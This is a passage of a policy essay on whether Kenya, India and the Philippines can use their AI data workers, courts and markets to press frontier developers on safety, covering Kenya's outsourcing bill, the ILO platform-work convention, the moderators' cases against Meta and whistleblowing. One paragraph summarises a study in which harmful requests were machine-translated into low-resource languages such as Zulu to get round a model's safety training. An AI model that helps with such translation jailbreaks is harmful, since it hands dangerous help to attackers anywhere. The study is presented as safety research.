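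The bill's wording is less sweeping than his promise. Clause 11 of Kenya's *Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* would make an outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract. The company could not defend itself by saying that someone else had benefited from the work. SOMO concludes that workers could still sue Sama but not Meta. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the bill as a way to regulate vendors. The clause does not expressly ban suing the client, though a court might decide that it makes the vendor alone responsible. The Standard's *Fury erupts over Bill silencing tech workers' rights* reports Cheruiyot as saying that Kenyan labour law would still apply.

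The Senate passed the bill on 7 August 2025 over the objections of tech workers, who said it had ignored their submissions. Kenya's main union federation also wanted the provisions protecting multinationals changed, according to The Star's *Atwoli calls for Senate review of Business Laws Amendment Bill* (2025). Thirty-six digital workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, but in June 2026 a judge dismissed the case as premature because Parliament had not finished considering the bill. In July it was still at its second reading in the National Assembly, according to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (2026). Kinyua says the bill has passed, perhaps confusing it with a different law of the same name that took effect in December 2024. That law covers banking, product standards and economic zones, according to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment)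 Act, 2024* (2025).

Clause 10 of the bill could help workers. It would count people who work remotely for outsourcing companies as employees, which would give them a firmer legal basis for organising. The majority leader in the National Assembly defended the change as an overdue update, allAfrica reported. In a radio interview that Kipruto reported, Wycliffe Alutalala, who chairs the Africa Tech Workers Movement, said the clause should also reclassify people hired online from contractors to employees.

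The bill would also require foreign investors to register and to show that they benefit Kenya through jobs, tax revenue and new skills or technology. A government that cared about frontier safety could add outside testing to these requirements. But a developer can buy ratings through a vendor without investing in Kenya, so it would not have to register.

India and the Philippines promote outsourcing too. An Indian scheme of the 2010s paid companies up to 100,000 rupees for each call-centre or back-office seat they set up, mainly in smaller towns. India's current AI programme funds laboratories that train people in data annotation. The Philippines gives tax breaks to outsourcing companies in its economic zones, and a 2024 law lets them keep the breaks while up to half their staff work from home. If Kenya refused work for safety reasons, vendors that left would find offices, trained staff and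 incentives already in place in both countries.

### The international standard on platform work

Governments have agreed on a common standard for some of this work. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour rules. At its 2025 conference, it decided to prepare a binding convention on platform work and a recommendation with more detailed guidance, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work in the platform economy*. On 12 June 2026, delegates adopted Convention No. 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, but ran out of time to finish the recommendation. The United States voted against the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

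The convention covers many data workers. Human Rights Watch lists data labelling and content moderation among the online tasks it covers, and Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) confirms that it applies to both employees and the self-employed. But *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* (2026) describes a digital labour platform as an entity that organises or facilitates work through digital technologies and automated decision-making systems. Remotasks would almost certainly qualify. A vendor whose supervisors hand out work in an office might not, unless its use of software to distribute tasks or score workers is enough to meet the definition.

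Some of the convention's protections would make strikes less risky. Platform workers have the right to organise and bargain collectively, whatever their employment status. They can also demand a written explanation and a review, with suitable human involvement, when an automated decision suspends or closes their account. Pay guarantees are weaker for self-employed workers, because governments need only consider whether a minimum wage should apply to them.

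These rights depend on ratification. Within a week of the vote, a Philippine labour group called on its government to ratify (Ecaldre, 2026, *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention*). A government that ratifies still has considerable freedom to decide who counts as a platform worker (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *From invisibility to protection*).

If India, Kenya and the Philippines all ratified the ILO convention on platform work, each would be less able to win work by treating platform workers worse than the others do. They could still compete to serve developers that refused outside testing, because the convention regulates how platforms treat workers, not how clients use the data. Governments could try to negotiate a similar treaty on AI safety, but the ILO took three years to get from putting platform work on its agenda to holding a vote, and countries ratify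 only after that.

### Which AI risks these governments care about

India, Kenya and the Philippines have acknowledged catastrophic risk from AI. They joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they agreed to help identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards. Neither statement required them to put pressure on a developer, and they would give up far more by imposing an embargo than they did by signing.

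Supplying countries' own policies give more weight to development and to nearer harms. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" among their seven principles. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists four kinds of risk named in the African Union's non-binding AI strategy of 2024: environmental damage; system-level problems such as bias and poor data protection; structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access; and threats to African values, including disinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. As summarised there, none of the four categories is devoted to a model that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon.

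Liz Orembo, a researcher who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, thinks the international safety agenda overlooks much of the harm AI causes in Africa. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use a system. Her examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and a welfare system that offers no appeal. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms in a country with weak courts and regulators.

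Orembo's argument suggests that an African government with limited influence might prefer to use it on something else. She calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate, so she isn't making a case against stricter thresholds. She doesn't speak for Kenya, but delegates at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, made similar arguments. Pakistan's delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards, and South Africa's asked for rules that reflect conditions in developing countries.

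A government could reasonably want lower catastrophic-risk thresholds and still decline to give anything up for them, because its people would be safer if a developer paused a dangerous model, whichever country had persuaded the developer. A country where Swahili or Tagalog is spoken would get a larger share of the benefit from tests of how well models work in that language. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's finding that AI systems have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides, and she wants African institutions to be able to test imported models themselves.

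Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, though Orembo says it still needs the technical capacity to evaluate frontier models. She suggests that African countries pool their experts in a regional institute under the African Union. Such an institute could ask a developer for access and test for dangerous capabilities and medical mistranslations at the same time. A developer might well agree, since better results in African languages would improve its product, but it could grant access without lowering any of its risk thresholds.

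## Where could the supply of people still give some influence?

Kenya's courts have put more pressure on a large American AI company than Kenya's government has. Since 2022, workers and other petitioners have brought three major cases against Meta, which develops AI models and runs Facebook. Meta has argued in each case that Kenyan courts have no authority over it, and the judges have disagreed every time. The courts have not yet decided whether Meta did anything wrong.

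### The moderators' cases against Meta

The first case began at Sama, which ran Facebook's first content moderation centre in sub-Saharan Africa. Staff in Nairobi watched videos of rapes and murders for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2024). In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, led more than 100 colleagues in trying to form a union to win better pay and conditions. Sama fired him. Its letter said he had put its relationship with Facebook "at great risk", Sajjad reports, so Sama seems to have seen the union mainly as a threat to its contract.

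Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging, among other things, human trafficking, union busting and poor mental-health support. Both companies deny wrongdoing. Meta also said it was outside the court's jurisdiction because its companies were American and Irish. In February 2023 Judge Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Motaung's lawyers persuaded him partly by pointing out that Meta offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue from them.

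By then the moderation centre was closing, with the loss of more than 200 jobs. Nothias attributes the closure to Meta, which gave the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg-based outsourcing company. In March 2023, 43 moderators sued all three companies, and by December the case had 183 petitioners. They said they had lost their jobs for organising a union and that Majorel, on Meta's instructions, had then refused to hire them.

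A labour court judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked on Facebook's own software. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ordered Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care. Mediation under a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga, then failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. The court also refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt.

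In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go ahead against Meta. But it lifted the orders protecting the moderators' jobs, because Ongaya had set no end date for them and had not heard the companies' side first, according to *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024). The judges also criticised his order on psychiatric care. The "true employer" ruling is best read as a preliminary view, since no trial has settled who employed the moderators.

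Progress has been slow since then. In February 2026 the labour court postponed a ruling in both cases, which delayed the trial again, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that in November the Oversight Lab, which Mutemi now runs, was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

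### A product-safety case that depends on a workplace

The other case concerns people who never worked for Meta or its contractors. In 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook users identified a chemistry professor, Meareg Amare, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to a rebel party. Three weeks after the first post, gunmen followed him home and killed him. In December 2022, his son sued Meta in Nairobi, along with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, and another Ethiopian who had been falsely accused in posts. They want Facebook to stop promoting hateful posts, hire enough moderators who know the local languages, and pay into a fund for victims.

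*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that the High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Meta's use of Kenyan labour therefore let outsiders challenge the safety of its product. Of these cases, this one comes closest to using a supply of workers to impose a safety condition.

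| | Motaung | Dismissed moderators | Ethiopian petitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | May 2022 | March 2023 | December 2022 |
| Main complaint | Working conditions and union busting | Unfair dismissal and blacklisting | Facebook spread hate speech |
| Kenyan court accepts the case | February 2023 | April 2023 | April 2025 |
| Latest reported step | Ruling postponed, February 2026 | Ruling postponed, February 2026 | Hearing on new evidence set for 12 November 2026 |

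Someone harmed by a frontier model could try the same argument if the developer used raters in Nairobi. Kenya's constitution lets the High Court consider threats to rights as well as violations, so a petitioner might not have to wait until harm occurs. But the link between the work in Nairobi and the harm would be weaker than in the Facebook case. The moderators' job was to catch posts like the ones about Meareg, whereas a rater who compares two answers has only a small influence on what a model later does.

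A developer could also leave before anyone sued. Meta told the court that Sama stopped moderating in March 2023, three months after the petitioners filed their case. If the petitioners had waited until the summer, they could not have relied on a working centre. They could still have used Gakeri's reasoning about products and advertising, but it depends on Kenyan customers, not Kenyan workers.

A ruling in the petitioners' favour might also be hard to enforce. If Meta ignored an award of damages and had few assets in Kenya, the petitioners would probably need an American court to enforce it. An order to redesign Facebook's algorithm would be even harder to enforce from Nairobi.

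New laws are unlikely to settle these questions soon. A Senate committee rejected Kenya's AI Bill in October 2026 because it feared that harsh penalties and compliance rules would hold back local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). A separate proposal would help petitioners by clarifying that unregistered foreign companies can sue and be sued in Kenya (Lawi, 2025, *Foreign companies without local presence to sue, be sued in Kenya*). The government's outsourcing bill would work against them, but Mutemi told Perrigo that the moderators' cases could survive it because they rest on constitutional rights.

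### Do lawsuits drive work away?

Sama stopped moderating content for Meta eight months after Motaung sued, and a media investigation later found that the work had moved to Ghana. Mutemi told SOMO that the message to other governments was "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move". The outsourcing bill suggests that Kenyan politicians are also aware of this threat.

But Meta kept buying Kenyan labour. Sama's staff in Nairobi continued to train Meta's AI systems, including those in its Ray-Ban smart glasses. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 job cuts because that contract was ending, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta had by then used the same vendor in the same city for more than three years while the two companies fought the moderators in court. The moderation work itself moved abroad, and Sajjad reports that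 Meta also faces legal claims over working conditions in Ghana.

The cost of losing a lawsuit could still deter buyers. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, which is about $28 million, or $930,000 each. If a court awarded them a tenth of that, each would get $93,000. A Sama worker who spoke to Arends earned about $230 a month, or $2,760 a year, while an American on $15 an hour would earn about $30,000 a year. Even the smaller award would cancel more than three years of the savings per worker from hiring in Nairobi.

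A developer can avoid most of this risk by treating workers decently, which costs far less than delaying a model. Liability for working conditions is therefore a realistic way to improve those conditions, but it can influence frontier safety only if courts accept claims like the Ethiopian one.

### Languages with few trained raters

A developer can replace an English-speaking rater in Nairobi with one in Manila, but probably neither can judge an answer in Zulu. Sajjad calls multilingual annotators "irreplaceable" for reducing bias but reports no test of what happens without them.

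In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 helped with less than 1 percent of the requests in English but 53 percent in Zulu. An attacker who could also try Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani would have succeeded with 79 percent. Criminals anywhere could have used this weakness, so safety training in Zulu would have protected people everywhere. However, the test is three years old, and newer models handle many more languages.

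Audits in India found a similar problem in other kinds of AI. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes three academic studies from 2021 and 2022 of commercial face- and speech-recognition services. The services did well on Western tests and much worse on Indian faces and voices. The studies don't isolate the effect of having too few Indian annotators, but they show that companies were willing to sell products with these faults.

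Other evidence suggests that companies will accept lower quality. The 2023 closure in Nairobi particularly affected moderators who worked in languages such as Hausa and Zulu, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*. Meta may have found other speakers through Majorel, but it did not keep the ones it had. More Amharic speakers would not have changed Facebook's priorities in Ethiopia. Gathimba writes that the company often chose milder measures there over deleting hateful posts, to protect its engagement figures.

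Local experts can also catch mistakes that someone using a dictionary would miss. Meta treated the Kikuyu word "tugeges" as a slur meaning "retarded Kikuyu". The Legal Journal on Technology's *Public Comment* (2025) argues that this was a serious misreading, and that Kenyan authorities see the word more as a political label for blind followers. But Meta would have needed only one or two Kenyan advisers to learn this, and it could have hired them anywhere.

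Few people are trained to rate answers in Zulu, but many speak the language, including about a quarter of South Africans. If a developer wanted 40 Zulu raters, the number OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, a ban would have to stop nearly every qualified speaker in South Africa and abroad from taking the job. The developer could also machine-translate its English safety examples into Zulu. If the ban worked, Zulu speakers would have a worse and possibly more dangerous model.

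South Africa might achieve more by offering help. A public institute could write Zulu safety tests and give developers access on condition that they publish their results. Developers would get tests they probably lack, at little cost. This could improve a model's behaviour in Zulu, but it would give developers no reason to lower their risk thresholds.

### What data workers see before the public does

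Sama's workers knew what Meta's smart glasses were recording before most of the wearers did. In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the glasses captured intimate video and sound, and that Meta disclosed little about how it stored or used the recordings. A worker whom Arends calls Grace said that Meta emptied the workers' task queues at around midnight on the day the report was published. Managers then started looking for whoever had talked to the journalists. Two months later, Sama announced the job cuts.

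Grace and her colleagues say Sama's managers told them the company lost its contract because of the article. Neither Sama nor Meta replied to Arends, so this is only the workers' account. Still, it illustrates a weakness in ordinary whistleblower laws, which can forbid Sama to dismiss the person who spoke but cannot easily make Meta renew a contract. More than 1,000 workers who may never have spoken to a journalist lost their jobs.

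Secrecy agreements stop most such information from getting out, and Sajjad proposes banning those that silence victims. The rule suggested earlier for Philippine contracts is narrower. It would let raters report dangerous answers to a regulator, which would keep their names secret, but they would still have to keep commercial secrets from competitors. The law should probably not encourage workers to publish what they find, since a rater who posted a model's instructions for making a weapon would spread the danger.

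A regulator could learn more from these reports if vendors also had to disclose their clients. Suppose raters at three vendors each report a few model answers that give real help with a biological weapon. No rater can tell whether these answers are rare mistakes, but a regulator that knows all three vendors serve the same developer can see a pattern. It can then ask the developer why its public safety report says the model refuses such requests.

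The developer may have a good answer to data workers' reports, since raters often see early versions of a model and red-teamers are supposed to provoke bad answers. Data workers also don't see the results of a company's internal tests, its discussions about risk thresholds or its release plans. Their reports would therefore be better at revealing failures a developer has missed or played down than decisions it has made in private.

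These reports could be particularly useful where outsiders can't test a system themselves. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across the global South over the past decade. In one case, Amnesty International tried to audit an Indian state's system but could not get access. A regulator with reports from people who had worked on a system would at least know what to ask for.

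California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover a rater who works for a vendor in Nairobi. Kenya could pass a law protecting that rater without California's agreement, though developers might then send their most sensitive work to countries with no such law.

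### Protests and resignations by developers' own staff

Employees at headquarters know much more and are harder to replace. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

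The staff changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Google also removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, so the result lasted less than seven years. The protesters were trying to keep their employer out of warfare, which is a different aim from making frontier models safer.

OpenAI's staff showed even more power in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Five days after his dismissal, the company announced his return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

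This threat met all the conditions for leverage. Most of the company's staff had signed it, Microsoft had promised them jobs, and the board could meet their demand in a day. But they used their power against directors whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not to its investors. An outside law firm later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal, so the staff were not opposing safety as such. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

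The resignations of 2026 were explicitly about safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that month that public attention to the risk had surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports (2026).

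On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged others to follow those who had resigned. No developer is known to have delayed a release or lowered a risk threshold because of the resignations or his appeal. Both may have affected politicians and the public more than the companies.

Bengio's advice involves a trade-off. If 100 of a developer's 1,000 researchers care strongly about safety and all of them leave, the company loses 10 percent of its researchers but nearly everyone who would have objected to a dangerous release. A joint threat to leave might achieve more, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, because managers can still prevent the departures by agreeing to something specific, such as outside testing. Coxon and Robinson had already left, so their employers could no longer keep them by changing course.

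A supplying country has no say in any of this, even if many of the researchers were born there, but it could make resigning easier for them. Someone on an H-1B visa who leaves a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. India could offer research posts to Indians who resign over safety. These posts would pay far less than jobs in San Francisco, so they would appeal mainly to people who were already close to resigning.

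### What workers add to a large market

A developer that hires raters in the Philippines instead of India still has no substitute for India's customers. In November 2025, OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans, which suggests it expects the market to be valuable later even if it earns little there now.

On the earlier numbers, a threat to withhold labour would add little to India's leverage. Losing 10 million hours of data work cost the developer $20 million, while the four-week testing delay cost $200 million. If the developer also stood to lose $300 million in Indian profits, it would accept the testing whether or not India withheld its workers. If it stood to lose $100 million, it would refuse in both cases. Withholding workers would change its decision only if the profits at stake were between $180 million and $200 million. If replacing the workers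 also delayed a release by a week, at a cost of $50 million, that range would widen to between $130 million and $200 million.

The comparison with computer chips supports this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes allowing only countries with certified safety rules to import the most advanced chips. This might work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas data work has hundreds of sellers.

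India's workforce could be more useful for checking compliance. If the government made outside testing a condition of selling AI in India, it would need people to do the testing, and India has plenty of capable engineers. It would also need access to the models, and developers' desire to sell in India would help it get that access. Indian raters could report failures that the tests had missed.

The same people could strengthen India's position in negotiations. India hosted the global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 but is not one of the eleven members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya and Singapore are the only members from the global South, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. India could supply the network with engineers and with tests in a dozen major languages, in return for a say in which dangers the network tests for. That could influence the safety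 standards developers follow, but it would take years and the other members would have to agree.

Kenya has a much smaller market, but it already makes agreements with large technology companies. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that an investigation by the newspaper The Continent found at least 12 publicly documented dealings since 2023, including with Microsoft on agriculture and Amazon on public infrastructure. The government could ask for incident reporting in the next agreement, in return for a contract the company wants. But many of the terms are secret, so Kenyans cannot tell whether the government has ever asked for this.
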